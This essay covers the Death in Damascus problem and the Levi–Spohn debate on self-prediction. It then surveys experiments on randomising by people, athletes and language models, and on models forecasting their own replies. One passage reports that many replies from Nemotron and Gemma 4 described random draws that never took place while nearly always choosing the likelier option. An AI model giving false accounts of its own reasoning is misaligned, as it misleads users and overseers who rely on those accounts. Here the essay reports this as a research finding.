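An article on the Alignment Forum, also called *Death in Damascus*, adds that an agent of this type would ask how Death decides whom to warn. Death can't truthfully warn everyone who is about to die. For example, a man might die in Damascus if nobody warned him, but flee to Aleppo and live if somebody did. Whether a person gets a warning can therefore depend on how he would respond to it, so he has a reason to choose a policy in advance.

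### Should a deliberating agent predict itself?

So far, the man has had a credence about where he will go while he is still deciding. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn think he shouldn't have one. Levi calls this view "deliberation crowds out prediction".

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, separates a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that an agent choosing among options must regard each as a serious possibility. The strong thesis is that the agent shouldn't assign the options any probabilities, not even 0.45 and 0.55, and can be certain only that it will do one of them.

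Spohn argued in 1977 that probabilities for acts "play no role in decision making". An agent chooses the act it prefers, regardless of how likely it was to choose it. White illustrates this in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* with someone deciding whether to get up. Suppose you think you will probably stay in bed and treat this as a reason to get up. If it persuades you, you will probably get up, so the reason no longer exists. Treating the forecast as a reason to stay in bed makes no more sense, because you decide whether it comes true.

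#### The betting argument

Many philosophers measure a person's credence by the bets that person would accept. If you would pay up to 70 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, your credence in rain is 0.7. Levi argues that this method gives absurd results when applied to your credences about your own choices.

Suppose you prefer red wine to white, and someone offers you a bet that pays $10 if you choose red. You can choose either wine with or without the bet, and at any price below $10, the best of these four options is to take the bet and drink the red. Your fair price for the bet is therefore $10, which means your credence that you will choose red is 1. By the weak thesis, white is then no longer an option. Principles of rational choice are supposed to rule out some of your options, but here they have nothing left to rule out. Levi avoids this problem by denying that you have credences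 about your options while you deliberate.

Spohn's version concerns betting odds. Suppose you prefer red to white by $5, and you are offered a bet that you will choose white. You would take the bet and choose white to gain $10, whether the stake was $1 or $100, but you wouldn't do so to gain $2. In a bet on the weather, you would risk $100 to gain $10 only if you were very confident of winning. In a bet on your own choice, only the gain matters, so your willingness to bet reveals nothing about how likely you think the choice is.

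Levi accepts that you could coherently have such credences, but says they would be useless for deciding. He concludes that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem. The story usually specifies how likely people are to take one box if the predictor expected it. To work out how likely the predictor is to have expected it if you take one box, you also need to know how likely each prediction is. Together, these numbers imply a probability for your own choice, which Levi thinks you can't use in deciding. Death in Damascus wouldn't be a proper decision problem either, since the man's credence about Death's location comes from his credence about his own.

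#### The replies

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz sets out and rejects Levi's and Spohn's arguments. He objects that Levi tests whether you would take the bet and drink the red together, which doesn't show that you would take the bet by itself. If you had any doubt about drinking the red, you wouldn't pay $10 for a chance to win back $10. Levi answers that when you consider the bet by itself, you aren't deciding what to drink, so you are free to predict what you will drink.

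A more basic reply is that bets are a poor measure of credence whenever making the bet affects the event being bet on. Eriksson and Rabinowicz, in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, show that this happens in many kinds of case. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives the example of a bet that pays him a million dollars if he falls asleep tonight. He is very confident that he will fall asleep, but if he had made the bet he would lie awake worrying about the money. No one would conclude that he has no credence about falling asleep. Joyce also thinks Levi relies on a flawed way of measuring belief. This reply seems right, and it applies to Spohn's version too, because the betting argument shows only that bets can't reveal these credences.

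Hájek also questions whether being certain that you will choose rationally makes deliberation empty. An agent may have that certainty without yet knowing which choice is rational, and may deliberate to find out. And if two wines are equally good, you can let a fair coin decide, and then your credence that you will choose the red should be 1/2.

Banning credences about your own options would have odd consequences. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence that he will go to Iraq, he can't have one that she will worry either. His credences would also have to vanish when he began to deliberate and reappear when he finished, although he had learned nothing to justify either change. A diner choosing what to drink can surely judge that she is more likely to have red wine than petrol.

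The remaining claim is that these credences are useless. Joyce partly agrees. He thinks it is always fallacious to reason "I am likely to do A, so I should do A", but points out that neither causal nor evidential decision theory permits this, because the probability of an act cancels out when its utility is calculated. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* counters with the example of Bob, who may enjoy doing the opposite of what he or others predict. If so, his forecast of his own choice affects how much he will enjoy each option, and taking it into account is not a fallacy.

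Death in Damascus is a second exception, and it doesn't depend on unusual tastes. The man's credence that he will go to Aleppo determines his credence about Death's location, so it affects the causal utility of his options even though it doesn't appear in the formula itself. For someone wondering whether to get up, the comforts of bed are the same whatever they expect to do. Spohn's claim therefore holds for most ordinary choices but fails when self-prediction pushes agents toward probabilities.

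Huw Price, who has defended Levi's thesis, more recently suggested a compromise in which a deliberating agent may have credences about its options, but these are "muted" and don't guide its decision. Hájek wonders what would make such states credences. The man also couldn't use muted credences about his own choice to work out where Death will be.

Both sides accept forecasts of later choices. White gives the example of someone deciding whether to phone their mother on Mother's Day who expects to say something cruel if they do. They are deciding whether to call, not whether to be cruel, so Levi's and Spohn's arguments don't rule out using the forecast.

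### Intentions as self-fulfilling predictions

David Velleman, another philosopher, holds that an intention is itself a prediction, so deciding and predicting don't compete. In his view, when you intend to get up, you believe that you will. You adopt this belief because you would like it to be true, and the belief then leads you to get up, because people want to understand what they are doing and so tend to do what they expect of themselves. According to *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, accounts of this kind might explain how people know what they are going to do without observing themselves.

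Velleman's agent can have more than one correct forecast to choose from. If you would get up after concluding that you will get up, and stay in bed after concluding that you will stay, the evidence doesn't determine which to conclude. You can believe either without making a mistake, which Velleman calls epistemic freedom.

Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, similarly argues that an agent's beliefs about its immediate acts are so closely tied to the causes of those acts that the agent can create its own evidence. This evidence outweighs whatever its past behaviour suggested. Joyce concludes that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about what they are about to do.

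An agent like this is compliant, so it can pick the forecast it prefers. *On decision-prediction fixed points*, a forum post about idealised agents that can model themselves, recommends doing this. It gives the example of self-confidence, where people who think they can improve will work at it and succeed, while people who think they can't won't try. Researchers have tested whether language models follow their own forecasts.

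But some predictions about oneself are not intentions. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, a man who has come into some money says that he will probably gamble it away. He agrees that he shouldn't and hasn't decided to; he is only reporting what people who know him would expect. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a volunteer whose thoughts neuroscientists control through an implanted chip. The neuroscientists say that they will send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime, so the volunteer predicts a walk without having decided on one. A decision also gives a person a view of their future, but that view rests on reasons for acting instead of evidence. Velleman can answer that neither forecast is an intention because neither person adopted it to make it true.

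He has a harder time explaining weakness of will. One reader of the forum post compares a person to two agents who share a skull, one of whom makes plans while the other likes lying in bed and partly controls the body. The planner may be wrong when it predicts that it will get up. Such a person's prediction is self-fulfilling only if the tendency to do what they expect is stronger than the temptation.

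The same comparison of strengths applies in Damascus. Suppose that the man likes to do what he expects of himself, and that this is worth up to 50 to him, in proportion to how strongly he expects it. Going is then worth 90 − 100a + 50a, and staying is worth 100a + 50(1 − a). These are equal when a is 0.40, so the liking lowers his credence that he will go from 0.45 to 0.40. For him to hold a firm intention to stay, the liking would have to be worth more than 90, the amount by which going would otherwise look better once he was certain of staying. A firm intention to go would require more than 110, which is more than his life is worth to him.

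## Experiments on randomising, with people and with language models

The man who met Death would have done best to toss a coin whose result Death couldn't foresee. A player in matching pennies also needs a coin, or something equally unpredictable, but usually has to play without one. Economists have tested for decades whether people can randomise in their heads, and researchers have recently given language models the same kinds of task.

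### People in the laboratory

Barry O'Neill published one of the best-known tests of the minimax theorem in 1987. In his game, two players each hold a Joker, an Ace, a Deuce and a Trey, and each shows one card at the same time. Player 1 wins the round if both show the Joker, or if neither does and their cards differ. Otherwise Player 2 wins. In equilibrium, each player shows the Joker 40% of the time and each of the other cards 20% of the time. Player 1 then wins 40% of rounds whatever Player 2 does. Against a Joker, for example, she wins only with her own Joker, which she shows 40% of the time. Against an Ace, she wins with a Deuce or a Trey, which she also shows 40% of the time in total. Each round has only two outcomes, so the prediction doesn't depend on how much the players value money or dislike risk.

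O'Neill's 25 pairs of subjects played 105 rounds each, for a total of 5,250 decisions. The average frequencies across all players were close to the predicted ones, which O'Neill took as support for the theory.

But averages can hide predictable players. If 40% of the subjects had always shown the Joker, and the rest had split evenly among the other cards, each always showing the same one, the averages would have been perfect and every player's next card would have been obvious. A player who wants to be unpredictable needs both the right frequencies and independence, meaning that her earlier choices don't help anyone guess the next one.

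Brown and Rosenthal (1990) reanalysed O'Neill's data in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis* and found strong evidence that players' choices depended on earlier ones. Several players were reacting to their opponents' past moves. Brown and Rosenthal interpret this as a sign that the players didn't believe their opponents were playing minimax, since nobody can gain by studying the past moves of an opponent who is. They also found no evidence that players came closer to minimax with experience.

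Individual players also chose their cards with the wrong frequencies. In equilibrium, a player must win equally often with each card, because otherwise she could do better by showing the more successful card more often. *Nash at Wimbledon*, a study of tennis serves, tests this prediction on O'Neill's 5,250 decisions and overwhelmingly rejects it.

Individual habits may be part of the explanation. Okano had people play O'Neill's game either alone or in teams of two who could discuss their choices freely. For some cards, individuals who played the card often in the first half of the session also tended to play it often in the second, but teams showed no such pattern.

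Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt avoided the problem of repeated play by having each subject choose only once. They used the game with uneven prizes, in which Row's equilibrium strategy is to play Top half the time, however large her prize k. When k was 2, which makes the game symmetrical, 48% of Row players chose Top. When k was 8, 96% did. The 48% is close to the equilibrium prediction, but an even split in the group doesn't show that anyone in it randomised.

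In that second game, 16% of the people in Column's position chose Left, close to the 12.5% that equilibrium requires. Because they chose Left slightly too often, Top was the better choice for Row. It earned an average of 0.16 × 8 + 0.84 × 1 = 2.12 times the base prize, while Bottom earned 1.84 times. But choosing Top made the Row players very easy to predict. A Column player who knew what they would do could have chosen Right every time and earned an average of 1.96 times the base prize, instead of the equilibrium payoff of 1.5 times.

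Some people randomise deliberately even when they have no opponent. Foster cites an experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva in which subjects had to choose between two lotteries, and 29% of them gave up a little money at least once to let a simulated coin toss decide.

### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

Students playing for small prizes may have little reason to learn to randomise. Professional athletes have a much stronger reason, because they play similar games for years against opponents who study them.

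A tennis server chooses whether to serve to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver tries to guess which. If a server won 65% of points by serving left and 60% by serving right, she should serve left more often, until receivers adjusted and the difference disappeared. Mark Walker and John Wooders tested this in 2001 with ten matches between top players. The winning rates in the two directions were nearly always close enough to be consistent with the theory. *Nash at Wimbledon* repeats the test with about half a million serves. Despite having far more data than O'Neill's experiment, it finds no rejection of the theory for professional women comparable to the one for O'Neill's subjects.

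According to *Nash at Wimbledon*, however, the direction of each serve is not independent of the last. Both men and women change direction too often to be choosing at random, on first and second serves. They seem to share the common misconception that a random sequence shouldn't contain long runs. An opponent can exploit this habit. In matching pennies for $1, a player who switches sides 60% of the time still plays heads half the time in the long run, but an opponent who always bets on a switch will win 60% of the rounds and gain an average of 20 cents per round.

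Penalty kicks in soccer come closest to the theory. The ball travels so fast that the goalkeeper must choose a side before seeing where it is going. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied 1,417 penalties in work he published in 2003, mirroring the directions for left-footed kickers. Kickers scored 58% of the time when both players went left and 70% when both went right. They scored 95% of the time when the kicker went left and the goalkeeper right, and 93% when it was the other way round. For the goalkeeper to be indifferent, the kicker must go left with a probability p that satisfies

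58.3p + 92.9(1 − p) = 95.0p + 69.9(1 − p),

so p is about 0.39. Kickers actually went left 40% of the time. The equilibrium probability for goalkeepers is 0.42, and they also went left 42% of the time. Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose had reached similar conclusions in 2002 from 459 penalties in the French and Italian leagues.

Palacios-Huerta also found that players' successive choices were independent. Kickers do better at this than tennis players, possibly because days or weeks pass between one penalty and the next, whereas a server has just seen where the last ball went.

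It is less clear whether athletes can randomise in general. In 2008, Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that soccer players in laboratory card games, including O'Neill's, used almost exactly the equilibrium frequencies and made each choice independently of earlier ones. Other economists gave the same games to students and to professional bridge and poker players, and found that their choices did not fit the equilibrium predictions. A skill that a kicker learns on the field may therefore not carry over to other games.

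### Language models in the game with uneven prizes

Language models might seem better suited to mixing than people are, because the software that runs them already draws each token at random. Foster separates two tasks a model would have to perform, choosing the right mix and then carrying it out so that its choices have the right frequencies over many runs.

To test the first step, Foster gave Goeree and Holt's game to six models. He ran Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on his own hardware, and used Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash through their makers' services. The prompt described a single choice made at the same time as "another participant" and listed both players' earnings for every outcome. It didn't mention equilibrium or tell the model to randomise. Each decision was made in a new conversation. Foster varied the letters that stood for the actions and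 the order of the actions, because labels and positions influence both people and models.

With reasoning turned on, all six models responded to Row's own prize, as people do. At k = 8, they chose Top in 95 to 99.7% of replies. For Gemma 4, all 40 replies were Top in 65 of the 72 versions of the prompt at k = 4 and k = 8. At k = 2, where the prizes don't favour either action, all six models almost always chose whichever action Foster had listed first.

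Reasoning made this worse. When Foster told the models to reply at once with a single letter, Nemotron chose Top 55% of the time at k = 8 and Qwen3.8 chose it 65% of the time. After reasoning, they chose it 97% and 99% of the time. The immediate answers were not good mixing either, because they depended on irrelevant details such as the letter used to label an action. Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labelled Z than when it was labelled W. Raising the temperature made the answers to each prompt more varied, but it pushed them toward one half whether or not one half was correct. At k = 8, Gemma 4, playing as Column, chose Left 28% of the time at the lowest temperature and 32% at the highest usable one, although equilibrium requires 12.5%.

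#### Computing the mix and then picking one action

The models failed even though they could usually do the mathematics. Foster read 68 of the replies from the games with k = 4 and k = 8. In all of the sampled replies from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and in 17 of the 20 from Haiku, the model worked out the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top.

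In most of its replies as Row, Qwen3.8 assumed that Column was equally likely to choose either action, which makes Top look better. As Column, when it chose Right, it often pointed out that Right has the larger probability in equilibrium, as if the likelier action were the correct answer. When it chose Left, it noted that it would earn the same either way and broke the tie by looking at the two players' combined earnings.

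Gemini's predictions about the other player changed with its role. As Row, it usually predicted that Column would choose Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would be tempted by the large prize, and it chose Right in every reply at k = 4 and k = 8. A Row player who expected Column to reason like this would choose Bottom. Gemini had evidently learned about the original experiment, since it named Goeree or Holt in 42% of its replies as Row when k was 4 and the base prize was $100, but this didn't lead it to mix.

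This is the indifference puzzle in practice. When two actions are equally good, a model gains nothing by tossing a coin to choose between them, but an opponent who expects this reasoning can exploit the model.

Gemma 4 and Haiku did come fairly close to equilibrium in one position. As Column at k = 8, they chose Left in 15% and 17% of replies. Their reasoning led to different tie-breaking arguments on different runs of the same prompt, so their answers varied and an observer would have seen something like a mixed strategy. But the match with equilibrium was mostly a coincidence, because the size of the prize barely affected how often they chose Left. When the prize was halved to k = 4, the equilibrium probability of Left doubled to 25%, but the two models chose it only 16% and 19% of the time.

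Choosing Top without randomising can be reasonable in this game, because Foster told the models that they would choose only once, and a player who is sure that nobody has predicted her choice loses nothing by choosing Top. This justification doesn't apply to his second task, which has no opponent and specifies the probabilities to use.

### Carrying out a stated mix

In this task, the prompt names two letters and tells the model to choose one of them with a given probability. Foster used nine probabilities, from 1 in 100 to 99 in 100. A model that followed the instructions exactly would choose the less likely letter in about 166 of every 960 decisions with unequal probabilities. Haiku and Gemini never chose it, and Luna chose it 6 times. When Gemma 4 answered immediately, it chose the more likely letter in all 23,040 replies across six temperatures.

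People tend to make the opposite mistake. When they have to guess which of two events will happen, they often guess the more common one about as often as it occurs. If it happens 70% of the time, they guess it about 70% of the time, although they would be right more often if they always guessed it. This habit, which psychologists call probability matching, costs them money in a guessing game but would help them in Foster's task.

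Many of the models' replies described a random draw that never took place. Foster searched the reasoning for certain phrases and found that 82% of Nemotron's replies and 65% of Gemma 4's gave the result of an imagined draw. Yet of the 3,840 decisions with unequal probabilities, Nemotron chose the less likely letter in 46 and Gemma 4 in none, when about 666 would have been correct. The imagined draws must have favoured the likelier letter nearly every time. In 88% of its replies, Nemotron also correctly stated that it couldn't produce a random outcome.

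Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight earlier models for a "1" with probability p and a "0" otherwise, and found the same behaviour. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a "1" in 2% of replies when p was 45%. The share of "1"s stayed near 0 until p reached one half and near 1 afterward. Setting the temperature to its maximum of 2 made almost no difference.

The step was strong enough to override the models' other preferences. When asked for even odds, Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured "sun" over "moon", especially when "sun" came first. But when Yang and Zhang lowered the requested probability of the first word to 49%, the model never chose it, whichever pair of words they used. Results were similar when the models had to work out the probability themselves. In one prompt, a fragment of genetic material could have come from either of two genes, and other fragments implied a 40%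 chance that it came from gene A. All five models tested on this prompt concluded that they should answer "A" 40% of the time, but they almost never gave that answer.

Like the models' response function, Bob's is a step, but it goes down instead of up. A stated probability leads the models to choose the likelier option, as a compliant agent would.

#### Rock, paper, scissors

A model told to choose with equal probabilities has no likelier option to default to. In *The Illusion of Randomness*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to work out the equilibrium of rock, paper, scissors and then choose a move. Each model played 100 separate games. All of them correctly stated that a player should choose each move a third of the time, but none did.

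Guo and colleagues measured the failure by total variation distance, the share of choices that would have to change for the actual frequencies to match the intended probabilities. A fair three-sided die would score about 0.06 over 100 games by chance. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with 0.107. Qwen 2.5 Max scored 0.667, the highest possible score, which means it made the same move every time.

Most of the models favoured rock. Word frequency in the training data does not seem to explain this, because "paper" is much more common than "rock" in every collection of text that Guo and colleagues checked. When they replaced the three names with meaningless ten-letter strings, the choices were still far from even. Listing the moves in a different order changed many models' choices. GPT-4.5, for instance, usually chose the move that beats whichever one came first in the prompt, apparently because it treated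 the first move as the opponent's likely choice. Using larger models or changing the temperature did not help. An opponent who knew the model and the prompt could have exploited all these patterns, even though the models could identify unpredictable play as the right strategy.

#### Showing a model its earlier choices

People who try to look random tend to switch too often, and five of Foster's six models did the same when they could see their own record and had to use equal probabilities. With unequal probabilities, some of them instead chose each letter a set number of times. When told to choose a letter with probability 1/3 in each of ten decisions, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, whereas independent draws would give exactly three in about 12. Anyone counting could have predicted the last few choices in many of these sequences. Haiku, Luna and Gemini hardly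 used the record when the probabilities were unequal and went on choosing the likelier letter almost every time.

Yang and Zhang saw the same kind of correction within a single reply. When they asked for two answers, each with a 49% chance of being "1", the first was nearly always "0" and the second nearly always "1". The average was almost right, but anyone who knew the pattern could predict both answers. When they asked for ten answers, each with a 15% chance of being "1", four of the five models gave exactly one "1" far more often than independent draws would. The fifth, Qwen 3, gave no "1" in 98.8% of its replies, compared with 20% for independent draws.

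Language models still randomise poorly when they write longer lists. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions. When models wrote 1,000 numbers in one reply, the median model passed statistical tests on 7% of the distributions. When each number came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models passed on none. The errors also affect practical work. For example, models that write multiple-choice questions don't spread the correct answers evenly across the positions, even when told to.

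### Distributions that models can describe but not sample from

A model can fail at these tasks even when it understands the probabilities. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and it answered A in all 200 separate conversations. When they asked it in a single conversation to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%.

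They repeated this on five tasks and tried eight ways of getting one random answer at a time, including examples, warnings about bias and step-by-step reasoning. The average total variation distance for these methods was between 0.43 and 0.52. Two other methods asked for a description, one as a list of examples and the other as a set of probabilities, and both scored 0.03.

Opinion surveys are a more convincing test of whether a model can describe a distribution, because the model has to know the distribution and can't just repeat numbers from the prompt. Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents, telling the model to answer as a person of a certain age, sex, income and so on. Jang and colleagues did this for 100 questions from American surveys. In a smaller set of repeated trials, 57% of the combinations of simulated person and question produced the same answer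 all 50 times. The pooled answers differed from those of real Americans by a distance of 0.46. When the model instead estimated the distribution of answers directly, in one reply per question, the distance fell to 0.22.

#### Why the temperature doesn't help

In some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, the network's scores for the top two answers differed by more than 14. At temperature 1, a gap of 14 makes the first answer about 1.2 million times as likely as the second. At temperature 2, the highest that GPT-4o allows, it is still about 1,100 times as likely, so the decoder almost always picks it even though it samples at random correctly. A 70/30 split from the same gap would require a temperature of 14/ln(7/3), or about 17.

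Asking the model to follow a sampling procedure in its reasoning doesn't help much either, because the procedure begins with a random number, which the model is bad at choosing. Asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of replies. When Jang and colleagues told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of replies. Asked for a number from 1 to 10, it chose 7 in 97% of replies.

#### The effect of post-training

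A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection (pretraining), and its developers then train it to follow instructions and give good answers (post-training). Jang and colleagues compared three small models before and after post-training. On five sampling tasks, the average distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. The pretrained models weren't reliable either, and all three failed on the tasks with five uneven options.

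OLMo 2's developers have released a version from each stage of training, and the gap grew with each stage. The distance was 0.236 after pretraining, 0.321 after training to imitate example answers, 0.411 after training on people's preferences between answers, and 0.442 after training that rewarded answers a computer could check. More training doesn't always widen the gap. A version of Qwen2.5 with further pretraining, mostly on computer code, had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than the original.

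Jang and colleagues also took the difference between Qwen2.5's weights before and after post-training and added different amounts of it to the pretrained model. The distance was 0.198 with none of the difference, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. This is good evidence that the post-training update causes much of the problem, at least in models of this size.

Yang and Zhang suspect that the cause is training on questions with one correct answer, since a model that sometimes gives its second-best answer to such a question will score lower. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral's published training consists mainly of imitating examples and still had a large effect. Jang and colleagues suggest scoring groups of answers together during training, so that a model can be rewarded for giving the right mixture.

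### Random-number tools and generated strings

A model that can't produce randomness itself can sometimes get it from a tool. In a further test, Foster offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, and left them to decide whether and how to use it. In the task with stated probabilities, they used it in almost every decision. The average error across the nine probabilities fell from between 15 and 19 percentage points without the tool to between 2 and 3 points for the commercial models and about 1 point for the others, roughly what chance variation alone would produce.

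The models also followed the number, although an agent that reads the result of its own coin toss can still defy it, as Bob would. In nearly every decision, they turned the number into a letter by a rule that gave the stated probability, such as choosing the named letter if the number was below that probability. All of the other models' decisions with a draw fitted at least one of the two simplest rules, as did all but 8 of Qwen3.8's. Because these models don't rebel against the draw, a visible draw serves them as well as a hidden one, provided that their opponent can't see it.

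The tool was less effective in the game with uneven prizes. The table shows how often each model chose Top at k = 8, where equilibrium requires 50%, and how often it requested a number at that prize in either position. The last two columns show how much an opponent could gain by learning the model's habits, as a percentage of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, averaged over all versions of the game. To estimate this, Foster used half of a model's replies to each prompt to choose the opponent's best action, then measured that action's payoff against the other half.

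| Model | Top, no tool | Top, with tool | Requested a number | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95% | 55% | 99% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98% | 58% | 85% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 78% | 38% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99% | 74% | 56% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97% | 53% | 93% | 56.2% | 13.7% |
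| Gemma 4 | 100% | 99% | 2% | 24.1% | 11.1% |

With the tool, Foster couldn't distinguish the opponent's gains against Haiku and Luna from zero, though Luna's frequencies were still measurably off. The other four models remained exploitable. Gemma 4 requested a number in 98% of its decisions when k was 2, but almost never did when the prize was larger. Nemotron usually requested a number but used it to carry out the wrong mix. As Column at k = 8, it chose Left 31% of the time instead of 12.5%.

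Choosing a mix and carrying it out are therefore separate abilities. Gemma 4 can calculate the right mix for the game, and with the tool it can carry out a stated mix almost perfectly. It fails because it doesn't combine these abilities when one action looks more attractive. A user who knows the right probabilities in advance can avoid this failure by stating them in the prompt and supplying the tool.

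#### Making randomness from a string

One method that works without a tool is to vary the prompt, so that the randomness comes from whoever varies it. A model that gives a fixed answer to each version of a prompt may still answer different versions differently. When Jang and colleagues shuffled the options and rephrased the questions in their survey test, the distance from real Americans' answers fell from 0.46 to 0.36.

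In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) instruct the model to supply its own randomness by writing a random string of characters and then calculating its choice from the string. Suppose the string is "k7Q". Computers store these characters as the numbers 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. To choose among rock, paper and scissors, the model can divide the sum by 3 and use the remainder to pick an option. Here the remainder is 0, so it picks the first option, rock. To choose heads with probability 30%, it can divide the sum by 10 and answer heads if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2. Here the remainder is 3, so it answers tails. In practice the strings are longer, and the models devise the calculation themselves.

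This works because adding many slightly random characters cancels out their biases. Suppose each character's number is even with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and the model answers heads if the sum is even. Misaki and Akiba prove a bound that here puts the probability of heads within 0.5 × 0.4ⁿ of one half for a string of n characters. The error is at most 0.2 for one character, 0.032 for three and about 0.00005 for ten. A second theorem covers characters that depend on one another, but it requires a more complicated calculation than a sum.

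The string gave much better results than a plain instruction. Misaki and Akiba scored five models by Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, multiplied by 1,000. For a coin with a 30% chance of heads, GPT-4o scored 117 without the string, the same as answering tails every time. With the string it scored 9.6, which corresponds to an error of roughly 13 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at greater length, improved from 70 to 1.5, about as good as an ordinary pseudo-random generator, which scored 1.9. Using 50 paraphrased prompts with shuffled options worked nearly as well for equal probabilities but not for unequal ones.

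GPT-4o had failed when Jang and colleagues led it through a sampling procedure. The first step probably explains the difference. A single number such as 42 comes from one or two tokens whose probabilities are already very uneven, whereas a long string gives the decoder many chances to choose between tokens that are almost equally likely.

Misaki and Akiba also tested the method against ten rock-paper-scissors programs that look for patterns. Each match lasted 100 games, and the programs could see all earlier moves, but the model could not. A model that chose freely lost consistently, and one given a simple instruction to play randomly did better but still lost on average. With the string method, the average score was close to zero, which is the result the minimax theorem guarantees to a player who randomises evenly.

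Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often get the method's arithmetic wrong. Misaki and Akiba also found that a model sometimes used only the first character of its string, which was often the same one, so its choices were biased again. A model also has to choose the probabilities itself. They are obvious in rock, paper, scissors, but in the game with uneven prizes a model would have to settle on them and then decide to write a string at all, which is where Gemma 4 went wrong with the tool.

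## Experiments on language models forecasting their own outputs

When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to split its answers 70/30, it could repeat the ratio but answered A every time. Forecasting its own behaviour should be harder for a model than repeating a requested ratio, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Researchers have tested whether models can forecast a single reply, the distribution of their replies to one prompt, and how often they show a given behaviour across many situations. The results depend heavily on which of these the model has to forecast.

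### What a perfect forecaster could score

Suppose a model answers a question with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it knows these probabilities exactly. If it always forecasts A, it is right 70% of the time. If it instead samples its forecast from the same probabilities, it is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Even complete knowledge of its own weights would not get it above 70%, because the weights don't determine the decoder's random draw.

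The model could also state the probabilities. Researchers can score such a forecast by its log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer that occurred. A forecast of 70/30 loses 0.357 if the answer is A and 1.204 if it is B, for an average of 0.611 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. This average is the entropy of the model's answer distribution (0.88 bits), and no other forecast has a lower average loss. A 50/50 forecast loses 0.693 on average, and an overconfident 90/10 forecast loses even more, 0.765. These losses exceed the entropy by 0.082 and 0.154, which are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences between the true distribution and each forecast.

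The right forecast also depends on the temperature. If the model answers A 70% of the time at temperature 1, it does so 84% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 60% of the time at temperature 2. At temperature 0 it always answers A, so a perfect forecaster would never be wrong. Researchers often test at this setting because each prompt then has one correct forecast. But a good score there shows only that a model can anticipate its most probable reply, and is weak evidence of how well it can forecast replies sampled at higher temperatures.

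### One reply to one prompt

In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what language models know about themselves and their circumstances, including how they would behave. In *Looking Inward* (2025), Binder, Chua and colleagues studied self-prediction in more depth with hypothetical questions. Each question quotes a prompt and asks the model to predict a property of the reply it would give. For example, a prompt might ask for the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji". If the model answers "Togo" in a separate conversation, the correct forecast of the reply's second character is "o". Other questions ask whether the reply would be an even number, or whether the model would choose the option that makes more money. Asking for the whole reply would be too easy, because the model could ignore the hypothetical framing and answer the prompt.

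The models had to forecast without writing out any reasoning. Before training, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour, and GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of task rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The correct answers came from the models' own replies at temperature 0, so a perfect forecaster could have scored close to 100%.

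To test whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same 30,000 examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted its own replies with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own replies with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more examples wouldn't have closed the gap. Binder and colleagues conclude that the models have privileged access, meaning knowledge of themselves that another model given the same information would lack. GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage (0.8 percentage points).

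Binder and colleagues also changed the behaviour of the trained GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any hypothetical questions. On prompts where its replies had changed, its forecasts matched the new reply 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour would have favoured the old replies. They suspect that the model simulates its reply internally and then reads off the property it was asked about. For example, if asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might arrive at "Fuji" and then report "u". The models failed at forecasts that would need a longer simulation, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

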